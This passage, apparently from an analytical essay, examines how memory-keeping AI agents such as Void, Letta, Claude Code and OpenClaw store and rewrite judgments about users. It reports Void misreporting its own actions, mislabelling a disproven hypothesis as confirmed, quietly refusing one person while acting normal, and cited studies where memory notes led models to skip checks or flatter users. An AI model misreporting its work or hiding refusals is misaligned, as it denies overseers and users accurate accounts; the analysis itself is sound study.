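One person made a comment about "stealing" access to X's services. Void recorded that they had clarified it was a remark about the platform's culture, not a literal suggestion, and that the administrator had confirmed this. In a hastier note, Void could have written that the user had encouraged theft. In another person's block, Void described a similar comment as a joke, "a recurring theme in this social circle". Void could evidently record an innocent meaning, at least when someone explained it or when it already knew the joke.

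In the note closest to the skipped-tests case, a user whom Void had already linked to one Bluesky account claimed to be someone else. The agent recorded the claim and its date, then added, "This conflicts with previous information." It didn't write that the user had lied, which allows for a joke, a shared account or a mistake in the agent's own earlier note. Such a mistake is quite possible, because Void's rules forbid it to treat two accounts as the same person until the administrator has verified the link, and the earlier note doesn't mention verification.

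### How Void handles disputed memories

When a user disputes a memory, Void's rules require it to give priority to the user's version and write a hypothesis with a confidence between 0 and 1, the evidence on each side, and a status of active, confirmed or disproven. This is a sensible design because the agent records its suspicions where it can revise them and has to look for reasons to doubt them.

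In practice, the agent seldom recorded evidence against its hypotheses. Only one of the eleven different hypotheses in the block lists any. The agent marked eight as confirmed and none as disproven, and none has a confidence below 0.8.

The label "confirmed" isn't reliable either. In one entry, Void hypothesized that it had wrongly credited a user with inventing a word. The user then provided evidence of having invented it, and Void concluded that its original memory was correct. This disproves the hypothesis, but Void marked it as confirmed with a confidence of 1.0.

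The two hypotheses about people's motives look weak. The agent was 98% confident that one user was deliberately contradicting themselves to test its memory, but it listed no evidence. It may have been right, since people may be tempted to play with a rule that favors the user's version, but an honest mistake or a fault in the agent's own memory could look the same. For the user accused of "adversarial communication", the evidence was the administrator's statement and the agent's recollection that this person often discussed abstract concepts that were hard to parse, though being hard to understand is poor evidence of hostility.

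An entry about another AI agent is fairer. Void had noticed contradictory statements by the agent, which explained that a migration had damaged its memories. Void recorded the explanation and added that some of the remarks "can be misinterpreted as fabrication". But in an earlier entry, Void had relied on the administrator's word and attributed the same kind of behavior to a smaller language model. Both entries are marked confirmed with full confidence, and both could be true, but Void didn't connect them.

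The format allows for more doubt. In *Analysis of Episodic Administrator Deactivations*, a blog post about the temporary loss of Pfiffer's account, Void gave one explanation a confidence of 0.7 and noted that it had no error logs to support that explanation.

### Rules on analysis and disengagement

Another rule is "Do not analyze users without their direct request." This seems to conflict with Void's guide to its own tools, which instructs the agent to look up a person's profile when their block has little information. The scratchpad's lists of topics look like results of such searches. In an archival memory dated 4 August, the agent also recorded giving a positive analysis of one account at a different user's request. The entry doesn't show whether the account's owner had also asked for the analysis, or whether the rule existed at the time.

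The rules on ending conversations are more detailed. If an exchange with a bot becomes repetitive, Void should first send a message to end it. If the bot keeps going, Void should report it to the administrator, mute it and ignore its notifications. A separate rule requires Void to leave unproductive conversations calmly, give a clear reason and reserve aggression for hate speech.

According to the rule, Pfiffer's directive followed "an incident of misapplied aggression" toward another account. The wording puts the fault on the agent. A note calling the other account provocative might have made the agent more aggressive the next time, whereas this rule requires it to change its own behavior. The rule doesn't describe the incident, so a reader can't tell what the agent said or whether the rule goes far enough.

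Void is less open with the person who supposedly tries to change its personality. The persona block tells the agent to refuse without saying so and to "act as normal", so the person has no occasion to object. The agent can't revise the entry with its ordinary tools because the block is read-only. The model reads the block in every conversation, including those with other people.

### One judgment as the agent wrote it

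The export also has a few minutes of the agent's activity, so one evaluative memory can be followed from start to finish. At 07:32 the agent received the command "Synthesize", which starts a period of independent work. It then:

1. searched its archive for earlier responses to the command,
2. chose a pending request from a user who wanted a "positive analysis",
3. read that person's recent posts,
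4. published a flattering blog post about them, and
5. saved an archival memory crediting them with "intellectual curiosity, aesthetic appreciation" and a playful style.

The agent saved this memory 52 seconds after the command arrived. Several of the posts it had read were crude or close to nonsense, and another reader could have described the user much less favorably. The user had asked for praise, which largely decided the result before the agent read anything. The agent did record in the memory that the user requested a positive analysis. If a later rewrite dropped that detail, the praise would look like an independent opinion.

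In the same log, the model suspects a motive where there probably wasn't one. When "Synthesize" arrived again, the model reasoned that the user was "likely testing my ability" to handle repetitive input. But the second and third commands each came about 35 seconds after the agent had finished its previous work, and *void*, the project's description, includes a setting that starts synthesis at regular intervals. The commands therefore probably came from a timer. The suspicion was a passing thought and not a stored judgment, but it resembles the hypothesis that a user was testing the agent's memory.

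Void's reports of plain events also contain mistakes. It counted the same command as the sixth and, 22 seconds later, as the seventh. It announced that it had created a new memory block, but the log contains no call that would have created one. Since an agent can be wrong about what it did a few seconds earlier, its notes about what other people did also need some checking.

### How much weight the example can bear

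These notes show that a model with self-edited memory can keep negative judgments of users, including judgments of their motives, and that actions accompany some of these judgments. They don't show how often this happens. The export leaves out the conversations behind most of the notes, so we can't tell how many of the seven judgments were deserved. The memory blocks for Bluesky users, Void's main audience, weren't attached. The agent had also written 24,482 archival memories by then, but the logged activity includes only the few that its searches returned. The rest could contain far more judgments or almost none.

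Void is also an unusual agent. It has a blunt persona, and people enjoy provoking it. It has instructions to expect attempts at manipulation, and its administrator corrects its tone, dictates rules and gives his opinion of other accounts. A support agent with polite customers would have less occasion and less encouragement to write such notes. The notes are in the first person no matter who prompted them, so it is often impossible to separate the model's opinions from Pfiffer's. Newer models have since overtaken Gemini 2.5 Pro and might write differently under the same instructions.

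### Void since the export

Void's memory problems continued for a while. In *On the Systemic Memory Leak*, the agent warned readers that it would perform worse until someone fixed the fault. The profile under that post describes Pfiffer as a Letta employee and Void as "strictly a personal project", which may explain why some repairs took time. Another of Void's posts, *The Architecture of a Social Agent*, still lists Gemini 2.5 Pro as its model.

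A second agent, Void 2, appeared later and ran on Gemini 3 Pro. In *Void 2*, it wrote that it shares its core memory and persona with sibling agents, while each works in its own context. All of them would have access to a judgment stored in that shared memory, much as they would with Letta's shared blocks. The original account moved to a newer version of Letta's software in December 2025 and was still posting in early January 2026.

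According to the project's current description, the agent's memory now also includes daily, monthly and yearly journals. Some decisions about unwelcome accounts have moved from the agent's notes to a separate file. When the administrator lists an account there, the software lets the agent answer only 10% of that account's messages, or another share he chooses. This is more predictable than a note saying "muted", but the administrator doesn't have to give a reason in the file either.

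It isn't clear whether Void is still running. Pfiffer wrote about Letta as recently as August 2026, but Void doesn't appear in the latest titles on his blog, *Cameron's writing*.

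## How notes change when they are merged and rewritten

Void's shared block of notes about people filled up, and the agent could add nothing more to it. Several agents now avoid this through consolidation, in which a model merges, shortens or rewrites existing notes, often between sessions. The people the notes describe are usually absent when this happens, and a later session may read only the rewritten version.

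### Reflection in Generative Agents

An early version of the idea comes from *Generative Agents* (2023). Park and colleagues put 25 characters, all run by GPT-3.5, in a simulated town called Smallville, where they talked, made friends and planned a party. *Beyond Memory Leaderboards* (2026) lists this work among three foundational systems for agent memory and credits it with introducing a running record of events and periodic reflection on them.

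Whatever a character perceives goes into a list of dated sentences called the memory stream. The model rates the importance of each new entry from 1 to 10. Cleaning a room gets a 2, and asking a crush on a date gets an 8. When the character has to act or speak, the software ranks the entries with this formula and puts the top ones in the prompt:

score = a₁ × recency + a₂ × importance + a₃ × relevance

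Recency shrinks by 0.5% for every game hour since the software last retrieved the entry, so after a game week without retrieval it has fallen to about 43% of its starting value. Relevance measures how close the entry's meaning is to the current situation. The software rescales all three scores to a range of 0 to 1, and the weights a₁, a₂ and a₃ are all 1.

Each retrieval resets an entry's recency score, so a frequently retrieved opinion of someone tends to stay near the top of the ranking. Emotional events also have an advantage because of their importance ratings. If the ratings in the stream run from 1 to 10 and are rescaled to run from 0 to 1, an entry rated 8 scores 0.78 for importance and an entry rated 2 scores 0.11. A note about one quarrel could therefore outrank notes from weeks of uneventful cooperation.

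The formula only decides which entries a character recalls. A separate trigger starts reflection, in which the model draws general conclusions from the entries. It uses importance alone, and fires when the ratings of recent events add up to more than 150. Nineteen events rated 8 would be enough, while it would take 76 events rated 2. In practice the characters reflected two or three times a day. For Klaus Mueller, a student, it worked like this:

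1. The software gave the model his 100 most recent records and asked for the three most salient questions they could answer. One was what topic Klaus is passionate about.
2. The software used each question as a search and collected the matching records, including earlier reflections.
3. The model inferred several insights and cited the records behind each one. It wrote that Klaus "is dedicated to his research on gentrification (because of 1, 2, 8, 15)".
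4. The software saved this sentence in the stream with pointers to the four records.

"Dedicated" is a favorable judgment, and it makes Klaus behave more sensibly. When asked which acquaintance he would spend an hour with, the version of Klaus without reflection picked Wolfgang, a dorm neighbor he kept passing in the corridor, while the version with reflection picked Maria, who shares his interest in research.

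The four records stay in the stream, so anyone who doubts the conclusion can look them up. Tracing a conclusion to its records gets harder as reflections build on other reflections and become more abstract. A character may also retrieve a later thought without the event behind it. Tom, another resident, remembered that he had to discuss the election with Isabella at her Valentine's Day party, but wasn't sure there was a party.

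### Letta's background agents

Letta's second agent edits the main agent's memory blocks in the background. According to Letta's *Sleep-time agents*, it receives the new messages after every five steps the main agent takes, unless the developer sets another interval. At the default interval, it may edit the blocks ten times while the main agent takes 50 steps. Letta calls what the second agent produces "learned context", meaning the most important information or insights from the conversation.

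The main agent can read the memory at any time, even while the second agent is still reasoning (Letta, 2025). It could therefore start a reply from a half-finished revision.

A thread on Letta's forum, *Optimizing `memory_persona` block*, reproduces the default text describing the second agent's purpose. The text lists the abilities to consolidate memories "into more concise blocks", "identify patterns in user behavior", and make inferences from the memory. This combination is risky for notes about people, because a model that has to write less and also find patterns in someone's behavior can do both by replacing several events with one description of the person.

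The thread's first poster complains that the default makes the second agent "kind of lazy" and asks Letta's support agent, Ezra, for something more active. A less active agent has an advantage here, though, because a note keeps its date if nobody rewrites it.

Ezra's first proposal includes a sensible standard of using specific details, such as dates, names and numbers, where available. A few messages later, Ezra offers a new version, described as more aggressive, without that standard. The next two full drafts also omit it, although nobody in the thread had objected to it. The agent lost a safeguard while rewriting a text, but the text was a set of instructions, not a note about a person, and one thread isn't enough to tell how often this happens.

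Letta's current version of the feature is called dreaming. According to Letta's *Memory & dreaming*, background agents review recent conversations either after a set number of steps or when the software compacts the context. If a developer turns on the setting "Agent reviews before applying", the agent itself reviews the changes in a second background conversation, without asking the user.

### Dreaming in Claude's products

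In March, Sawers (2026) reported in *Anthropic tests ‘auto dream’ to clean up Claude Code's memory* that Anthropic was testing a similar feature in its programming agent. The details come from unofficial sources, so they may not match the current version. A personal blog, *claude code autodream tested*, says that the feature runs when both more than 24 hours and at least five sessions have passed since its last run, or when the user types `/dream`. *How Claude Dreams* describes a background agent that reads transcripts of past sessions, corrects and merges the notes, and saves them to disk. *Dream*, another reading of the source code, says that the user sees only a brief message such as "Improved N memories".

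*source dump of claude code*, an unofficial copy, includes part of the prompt for this pass, with instructions to merge new information into existing files, replace phrases like "last week" with actual dates, and delete facts that turn out to be wrong. Actual dates are useful in notes about people, because "the user misreported the tests yesterday" would otherwise seem recent whenever the model read it.

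The same prompt refers the model to Claude Code's general memory instructions for what not to save. If the background agent receives the rule against negative judgments along with those instructions, the rule also applies when it rewrites notes.

Another instruction is that the model should "look only for things you already suspect matter" when it reads old transcripts. This saves time and money, since transcripts are long. But a model that has just read "user misreports test results" in the notes would have a reason to search for more false reports, and much less reason to search for the dozens of correct reports.

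Anthropic documents a similar feature for Managed Agents, its service for developers who run agents on Claude. *Dreams* describes a job that takes one store of notes and 1 to 100 transcripts and produces a new store. The job merges duplicates, replaces stale or contradicted entries "with the latest value", and adds new insights. It leaves the original store unchanged, so developers can compare the two and discard the new one if they don't want it.

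Developers can also specify what the pass should focus on. Anthropic's sample instruction is to focus on coding style and "ignore one-off debugging notes". That is reasonable for code, but a dated note about a person often records a one-off event too. If a pass ignored the note about the skipped tests and kept a general remark about the user's reports, the remark would remain without the evidence for it.

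### OpenClaw's nightly pass

OpenClaw now runs its dreaming pass by default, at 3 a.m. every day. The first two phases, light and REM, collect recent notes and conversations and look for themes. Only the third phase, called deep, can change `MEMORY.md`, the long-term memory file.

Before an entry gets into the file, the software scores it on six signals:

| Signal | Weight |
|---|---|
| How well the entry matched earlier searches | 0.30 |
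| How many signals it has accumulated | 0.24 |
| How many different searches found it | 0.15 |
| How recent it is | 0.15 |
| Whether it recurs over several days | 0.10 |
| How many concepts it covers | 0.06 |

The second, third and fifth signals all reward an entry for coming up again, and together they make up 49% of the score. None of the six measures whether the entry is true or fair. A complaint the agent looks up every morning would therefore score higher than a correction it never needed again.

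The later steps are much stricter. The software drops candidates from untrusted sources. A model then chooses which entries to add, merge or replace, but it doesn't write the new text. The software builds the file from the stored entries, and each new entry must keep a reference to the file and lines it came from. The software rejects any rewrite that would remove more than 25% of the earlier entries. These restrictions make it hard for "The build log lists the test step as skipped" to turn into "The user lied" during the pass, although "The user lied" would get through unchanged if it was already in the daily notes.

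| System | What starts a pass | What the model works from | What happens to the old text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generative Agents | Importance ratings above 150 in total | The 100 latest records and what it retrieves | It stays, and the conclusion points to it |
| Letta sleep-time agents | Every five steps by default | New messages and the memory blocks | The agent can overwrite it in the block |
| Letta dreaming | A set number of steps, or compaction | Recent conversations and memory files | Git keeps earlier versions |
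| Claude Code (unofficial sources) | A day and five sessions, or a command | Memory files and parts of transcripts | The model edits or deletes it |
| Anthropic's Dreams | A request from the developer | One store and 1 to 100 transcripts | The original store is unchanged |
| OpenClaw | 3 a.m. every day by default | Recent notes, conversations and `MEMORY.md` | The software saves the previous `MEMORY.md` |

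### Three rewrites of one note

An agent could turn a fair note into an unfair one without any hostile step, as in this invented example. The agent starts with the event note about the tests, which records that the user hadn't replied. By the second pass, it has also noted that the user called the documentation up to date when one page wasn't.

| Stage | Text | What is lost |
|---|---|---|
| Original | On 3 March the user wrote that the tests had passed. The build log for that change lists the test step as skipped. I did not merge. The user has not replied yet. | |
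| First pass | 3 March: user said the tests had passed, but the log showed they were skipped. | That the user had no chance to explain |
| Second pass | User has reported work as finished when it wasn't (tests, documentation). | The date, the log and the number of incidents |
| Third pass | User's reports are unreliable. | The events |

Each pass does roughly what Letta's default text describes. The first makes the note more concise, the second finds a pattern and the third draws an inference. The note shrinks from 160 characters to 30, which helps if the block is nearly full. But the last version evaluates a person, and a reader couldn't tell from it that the judgment is based on one skipped test step and one outdated page.

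Dates and qualifications are likely to disappear early because a sentence still reads well without them. "The user has not replied yet" also looks out of date after a week, which is a good reason to cut it if the model has been told to remove stale information. The model should instead check the transcript to find out whether the user ever replied. Ding and colleagues warn that consolidation can delete the exact date or identifier that a later action needs, while the summary still does well on tests of overall recall. For example, the third version would get full marks on the question "Has this user ever misreported results?"

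Repetition can make the evidence look stronger than it is. Suppose the agent recorded the skipped tests in a daily note, mentioned them in a progress log the next morning, and added a line to the user's profile. A model that consolidates all three entries may treat them as three incidents and write "repeatedly". Generative Agents has a version of this problem, because a new reflection can cite two older ones based on the same event.

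When OpenClaw reads transcripts, it removes passages that the software had marked as recalled memories, to keep the agent from recording its own notes again as new information. This probably wouldn't catch a paraphrase. If the agent told the user "I checked the log because of the earlier problem with the tests", that sentence would be part of the new conversation, and a later pass could count it as fresh evidence.

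### How long a qualification lasts

The following calculation is illustrative, and its starting number isn't a measurement. Suppose each pass keeps a given qualification, such as "the user has not explained this", with probability 0.8. If the passes are independent, the chance that it survives n passes is 0.8 multiplied by itself n times:

| Passes | Chance that the qualification survives |
|---|---|
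| 1 | 80% |
| 3 | 51% |
| 5 | 33% |
| 10 | 11% |

Even if each pass looks fairly reliable on its own, five passes lose the qualification about two times in three. OpenClaw runs one pass a night by default, so five passes take five nights, but its actual loss rate should be lower because it keeps unmerged entries word for word. If qualifications are lost independently, a note with two such qualifications would keep both through five passes only about 11% of the time. Raising the probability that a pass keeps a qualification to 0.95 would let 77% survive five passes, but only 36% would survive twenty.

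How many qualifications survive five passes depends on the assumption of independence. If the model always keeps certain kinds of qualification, which make up 80% of the total, and always cuts the rest, then 80% would survive the first pass and the same 80% would survive the fifth. An 80% survival rate after one pass is therefore compatible with anything from a third to four-fifths surviving five. Finding out which is closer would require following the same notes through several passes.

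The calculation also assumes that a lost qualification never comes back. This is true when the model rewrites from the notes alone, but a model that also reads the transcripts can restore the qualification if the transcript still exists and the model opens the right part.

### What the experiments can tell us

Reflection made the Smallville characters' answers more believable to human raters. Park and colleagues had 100 people watch a replay of a character's life, with access to its memories, and rank answers to interview questions by how believable they were. On a scale like the one used for chess ratings, the full system scored 29.89, against 26.88 without reflection and 21.21 without any memory. But the raters weren't asked to check the characters' opinions against the events, and a confident opinion of a neighbor could be very believable even if it was mistaken or unfair.

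Errors were often small additions to something true. Isabella knew that a neighbor, Sam, was running for mayor, and added that he would make an announcement the next day, which she and Sam had never discussed. Outright inventions were rarer. In 453 answers about whether one character knew of another, Park and colleagues found six that the memories didn't support. These answers were only about who knew of whom, so they don't give an error rate for judgments about what someone is like.

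The characters were also very polite, which Park and colleagues attribute to the model's training. Politeness might keep harsh conclusions out of the notes, but Tom still said in conversation that Sam was "out of touch with the community". The paper doesn't trace whether a reflection led him to that view.

The 2023 MemGPT experiment gives a rough measure of how much detail summarizing loses. GPT-4 scored 16 points lower when it had only a summary of the latest conversation than when it had the full text. The questions were about people's lives, but not their honesty or competence.

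Two studies from 2026 come closer to notes about people. Mao and colleagues found that agents sometimes dropped the source of a user's claim or recorded an opinion as a fact, and Zaman and Hoque saw ChatGPT record a passing cough as a persistent one. The three invented rewrites show the same kind of change. In both studies, however, the change happened when the model first wrote the note, so detail can be lost before there is anything to consolidate. Neither study followed a note through repeated rewriting. They make it plausible that a consolidation pass could turn "made one false report" into "makes false reports", but they don't show how often this would happen.

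### When rewriting removes a judgment

Consolidation can also make notes fairer. Suppose an agent wrote "The user lied about the tests" in March, and in April the user explained that they had opened the results for a different change. An agent that reads both the note and the April transcript during consolidation has reason to delete the accusation. Claude Code's prompt includes an instruction to make this kind of correction when new evidence disproves an old memory.

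Merging notes can also improve a judgment by combining the evidence behind it. If a user had asked the agent three times to hide failing tests from a manager, each note alone might look like a misunderstanding. A merged entry with all three dates would be a useful warning and more accurate than any single note.

Specific accusations are probably easier to remove than vague ones. An explanation from the user can contradict "The user lied about the tests", but hardly anything contradicts "User's reports are unreliable". Even ten correct reports don't disprove it, because an unreliable person is also right most of the time. If rewriting passes delete only notes that can be shown to be false, they will tend to remove claims about events and keep the conclusions about character drawn from them.

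The latest entry in memory can be less accurate than an earlier one. For example, a user might explain a mistake on Monday, and the agent might write an irritated summary on Tuesday that ignores the explanation. To choose between the two entries, a model would need to compare the evidence behind them as well as their dates, which it can only do if earlier merges and rewrites kept that evidence.

OpenClaw's limit on lost entries protects unfair entries as well as useful ones. In a file of ten entries, a nightly pass can remove at most two, since removing three would exceed 25%. If four of the ten were unfair remarks about the user, removing them would take at least two nights, even if the model recognized all four on the first.

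## How a later session reads a note about a person

A note has no effect on anyone until it is in a later session's context. The software can load it at the start, the model can open it after seeing it in an index, or a search can return it. Different text surrounds the note in each case, and the model has to rely on that text to tell who wrote the note and when.

### Notes that always load

If the software always loads a piece of text, a note inside it appears whatever the conversation is about. *PersistBench* (2026), a set of tests for long-term memory, describes the simplest arrangement with a formula:

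prompt = [M ‖ q]

In the formula, M is everything the system has stored about the user, q is the user's new question, and the bars mean the software joins them. The formula includes every memory, whether or not it is relevant to the question. If M contains "The user lied about the tests", the model reads that sentence before a question about holiday plans. *PersistBench* calls it cross-domain leakage when a memory from one area of life affects an answer about another.

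When Letta passes a memory block to the model, it adds a label, a description and a character count, but no author or date. An accusation therefore appears in the same format as the user's name and job. Unless the text itself gives a source, the model can't tell whether the agent, the developer or another agent sharing the block wrote it.

Claude Code loads the index of its auto memory and, in the April copy of the source code, labels it "user's auto-memory, persists across conversations". This label could equally describe notes written by the user or notes about the user. Other parts of the prompt explain that Claude writes these files, so the model can work out who wrote a note, but not which session it was written in.

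The index also shares an introduction with the instruction files that people write, which includes the words "These instructions OVERRIDE any default behavior and you MUST follow them exactly as written." That makes sense for a team's coding rules. But if an earlier session wrote "Don't rely on this user's test reports" in the index, a later session would read it under the same introduction, which would give a model's guess more authority than it deserves. The developers' comments in the code don't mention any test of whether the introduction makes models more likely to obey index lines.

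### Notes the model opens from an index

In Claude Code, a topic file enters the context only if the model decides to open it, and the model bases that decision mostly on the file's line in the index. If the note is more than a day old, the software adds a warning when the model opens the file. *记忆新鲜度* ("Memory freshness"), a page in an unofficial Chinese guide to the source code, quotes the wording. The model reads a sentence such as "This memory is 47 days old", followed by a reminder that memories are "point-in-time observations, not live state" and advice to verify them against the current code.

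The developers give a note's age in days because, according to their comment, models are poor at date arithmetic. A model is more likely to suspect that a note is out of date when it reads "47 days ago" than when it reads a raw timestamp.

The software calculates a note's age from the last change to its file, so an old note looks new after a model rewrites it. If an accusation dates from March but a background pass reworded it last night, the software would treat it as at most one day old and give no warning. A date inside the note would help only if the rewrite kept it. The guide describes the warning for files that the model opens or a search returns, but not for the index, so a judgment in an index line may never get one.

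### Notes a search returns

In many agents, a search compares the user's message with stored entries and returns the closest matches. Claude Code's version in the April copy is unusual because a second model does the choosing. *findRelevantMemories.ts*, another page of the Chinese guide, explains the steps:

1. The software lists up to 200 memory files, starting with the most recently changed, and reads only the first 30 lines of each.
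2. It sends a Claude Sonnet model the user's message and a list with each file's type, name, date and one-line description.
3. That model picks up to five files, and only those it is certain will help.
4. The software discards any file name that doesn't exist and passes the rest on, so that their text can go into the main model's context.

The model that chooses which notes to retrieve relies on their one-line descriptions and never sees their bodies. A file described as "user misreports test results" would match almost any message about tests, while "build log for 3 March" would match very few. If the user's explanation were in a separate file with a narrow description, the search could return the accusation without the explanation, and the main model would have no sign that anything was missing.

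Search results may also come with very little context. *Recalling Too Well* (2026), which tests whether memories make models too agreeable, gives the model its retrieved memories as a plain list under the words "Available memories", without authors or dates. One version of the test adds a disclaimer after the list to counter the tendency to agree.

A confidence score beside each note could help the model decide how much weight to give it, but only if the score changes with the evidence. *Where the Evidence Lives* (2026) reports a study of a companion agent called Lita, which wrote 402 observations about its users. Every observation kept its starting confidence of 0.3, and the software never flagged a contradiction. The software could connect two notes only if they shared at least three words. "The user lied about the tests" and "User had opened the wrong build log" share only "the" and "user",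 so it would not connect the explanation to the accusation.

### Claude Code's rules for reading notes

The April copy also includes rules for what Claude should do with a note once it has one. They come down to this:

- A memory describes what was true when Claude wrote it, which may not be true now.
- Before relying on a memory alone, Claude should check the current files or other resources.
- If a memory names a file, Claude should check that the file exists. If it names a function or a setting, Claude should search the code for it.
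- If a memory conflicts with what Claude observes now, Claude should trust the observation and correct or remove the memory.
- If the user asks Claude to ignore a memory, Claude should act as though the memory were empty and not mention it.

The last rule responds to a failure the developers had seen. After a user asked Claude to ignore a memory, it read the code correctly but added a remark like "not Y as noted in memory". Such a remark is a small annoyance when the memory concerns code, but "I'm setting aside my note that you lied" would be much worse to hear.

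These rules are sensible, but the newest models may not receive all of them because Anthropic has cut most of Claude Code's system prompt for those models.

### The tests in the source comments

In the developers' small tests, the success of the rule to check files and functions depended on its placement and heading. According to their comments, they compared two headings in March 2026. Claude failed all three trials with the rule under "Trusting what you recall" and passed all three with the same text under "Before recommending from memory". The developers think the second heading worked because it names the moment when Claude should act, while the first is abstract. That may be right, but six trials are very few. If the heading made no difference and three of the six trials were going to succeed anyway, all three successes would fall under the second heading by chance one time in 20.

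The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of the heading. The comment says only the heading differed, but it describes the successful version as an addition to the system prompt and the failed one as text left in its normal place. Position could therefore explain some or all of the difference, especially since moving the rule into a list had also made it fail.

According to the comments, the rule to check files and functions didn't carry over to slash commands, the short commands a user types to control Claude Code. In all three trials, Claude failed to check a remembered slash command, and the developers suggest that it doesn't classify these commands as files or functions. A rule about files that doesn't extend to a command in the same program seems unlikely to make Claude check a remark about someone's honesty.

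### What the next session can look up

A model that followed every rule would still have trouble with the note "The user lied about the tests". The rules work by having the model consult something outside the note, and this note doesn't name anything to consult.

| Note | What a later session can check |
|---|---|
| "The login code is in `auth.py`." | Whether the file exists and has login code in it |
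| "On 3 March the user wrote that the tests had passed. The build log for that change lists the test step as skipped." | The build log, and the transcript if it still exists |
| "The user assumed the tests had passed." | Nothing directly, though the model could ask the user |
| "The user lied about the tests." | Nothing |

If a note gives the location of `auth.py` and the file has moved, the model looks for it, doesn't find it, and corrects the note. It can't check in the same way an accusation that the user lied about the tests in March. The model can see from the current code whether the tests pass today, but it can't learn from that what the user believed in March. The rule to trust present observation doesn't help either, because an honest message today doesn't rule out an earlier lie.

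The model could ask the user, but the accusation includes no date, change or log, so the question would be something like "Did you lie to me about some tests?" With the event note, the model could ask whether the tests for the 3 March change ever ran, which a colleague might ask without offending anybody.

An agent that can't check a note has to believe it, ignore it or give it partial weight. A careful model might ignore it, and the warning about the note's age could make that more likely. But the warning mentions code and file references, so a model could treat it as irrelevant to a statement about a person.

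### A single note can change later answers

Experiments show that stored text changes what a later session does, although none described here uses a note that accuses the user of lying. The closest is in *The Memory Trap* (Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues, 2026). In one part of the study, a user tells the model about a setback caused by feedback that missed errors, such as a report someone approved without checking. The model writes a note with its memory tool. A new session then loads the note automatically and evaluates the user's work.

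The work the models judged included 40 sound arguments. Without a note about the user, five Claude models wrongly found flaws in at most 4% of them. With a note, Claude Sonnet 5 did so in 64.5% of cases, Opus 4.7 in 60.5%, Fable 5 in 53.9% and Opus 4.8 in 45.8%. The models also became harsher about poems. When the stronger of two poems was the user's, Opus 4.7 preferred it 55% of the time without a note and 24% of the time with one.

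These effects are large for one short note, but about 92% of the notes in this condition included an explicit rule for evaluating the user's work, so the models were partly following what looked like the user's instructions. An accusation such as "The user lied about the tests" includes no instruction, which could make its effect smaller. It is also a reason to doubt whatever the user says, which could make its effect larger. Running the same experiment with a note that describes an event in one condition and an accusation in the other would answer much of this question.

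Notes may also make a later session too soft on someone, as well as too hard. When users had asked for kindness after a painful event, the models chose the user's weaker poem 26 to 35 percentage points more often. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) used memory profiles that describe "the key personality of the user", and as its title suggests, information about a user often makes models more agreeable.

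Liang and colleagues also compared notes with the conversations behind them. Users had told the agent to stop asking for confirmation during minor chores, such as deleting an old to-do file. In later high-stakes tasks, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 skipped a necessary check in 35% to 81% of runs with their own notes, 10% to 60% with the raw transcript, and under 1% with no memory. A note may record only that the user doesn't want to confirm actions, whereas the model can see from the transcript that the user was talking about a to-do file. But for tasks with several items to process, the transcript was sometimes as harmful as the note, so keeping the original conversation doesn't fully solve the problem.

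Notes that sounded more sweeping didn't reliably do more damage, so a reader who finds an agent's notes mild can't conclude that they have little effect.

### Records and conclusions

If a judgment is a conclusion from events, it matters whether agents do better with the events or the conclusions. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, tested this with three open models on simulated household tasks, online shopping and school science experiments. The agents practised over ten rounds and then attempted new tasks. Averaged over all nine combinations of model and task, the results were:

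| What the agent kept between tasks | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Records of past attempts and their outcomes | 53.5% |
| Rules and summaries drawn from those records | 49.0% |
| Both | 49.3% |
| Records only, with temporary guidance for each task | 59.9% |

In the best arrangement, the agent drew conclusions from its records for the task at hand and then discarded them. When Wang and colleagues had the agent store those conclusions instead, its success rate fell in all four settings they tried. The largest drop was from 54.7% to 26.7%, with Llama 4 Scout on the household tasks, and the smallest was 3.3 percentage points.

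The paper's title is a little more negative than its results. A standard agent with no memory between tasks averages about 41% across the same nine settings, so even the stored rules were better than no memory on average. The harm came from adding conclusions to existing records.

Wang and colleagues think that a mistaken rule can lead an agent to take mistaken actions, and that the agent can later relearn the rule from its records of those actions, even if someone has deleted the original. They found associations between earlier and later rules that fit this explanation but don't prove it.

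Something similar could happen with people. An agent that has noted "user is difficult" might be curt, the user might be curt in return, and the new conversation would seem to confirm the note. This is only an analogy, because the study had no users. The study's agents were also told whether each attempt had succeeded, but an agent gets no such feedback on its opinion of a person. That might make stored opinions of people worse than stored rules about shopping.

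The study gives some support to storing event notes about people and leaving the conclusions to whichever session needs them. A later session that reads the event note about the skipped tests could check the log, merge the change and forget its suspicion.

### Repeating the last response

In *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025) found that when a new task closely resembles one in a record the agent has retrieved, the agent tends to produce an output similar to the recorded one. They call this pattern experience-following.

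Suppose the same user writes "The tests passed, go ahead and merge" again in April. An agent that retrieved the March record would probably open the log and hold back the merge if the tests hadn't run, as it did in March. That would be a good habit, but if the agent had merged in March without opening the log, it might repeat that too. And if the record included a sharp reply to the user, the agent could copy the tone along with the check.

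The experience-following finding concerns records of whole tasks. A note such as "The user lied about the tests" contains no task or response, so the model would have to generate a reaction without an example to follow, and the finding doesn't predict what that reaction would be.

### When the note is about who the user is

*The Personalization Trap* (Fang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models on emotional understanding, with questions such as how a man called Kevin would feel after an unexpected promotion (the correct answer is joy). The models answered with no information about the user, with a profile of a wealthy and well-connected user, and with a profile of a user facing social or economic barriers.

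Since the questions were about Kevin and people like him, the profile shouldn't have mattered. Fang and colleagues removed nine questions whose answers might reasonably depend on the user's background, leaving 33. Even so, results changed significantly for 11 of the 15 models:

| Model | No profile | Advantaged user | Disadvantaged user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 90.9% | 80.1% | 77.4% |
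| DeepSeek-R1 | 84.9% | 81.6% | 76.6% |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 84.9% | 64.9% | 62.2% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 63.6% | 69.9% | 69.5% |

Six models did significantly better for advantaged users than for disadvantaged ones, and one did better for disadvantaged users. But for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 3.2 90B, most of the loss came from having any profile. Claude 3.7 Sonnet dropped almost 11 points with the advantaged profile and less than three more with the disadvantaged one. An irrelevant description can apparently lower a model's performance even when it is favorable.

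These profiles describe social position, not behavior, and the models are now old. The study shows that a description of the user can affect the answer to an unrelated question, but not how a model would treat someone described as dishonest in their profile.

### How often "the user lied" would be right

How much weight a later session should give an accusation depends on how often such accusations are correct. As an invented example, suppose that in 1,000 conversations, users lie in 2% and make an honest mistake in 20%. The model that writes the notes records "the user lied" after 90% of the lies and 25% of the honest mistakes.

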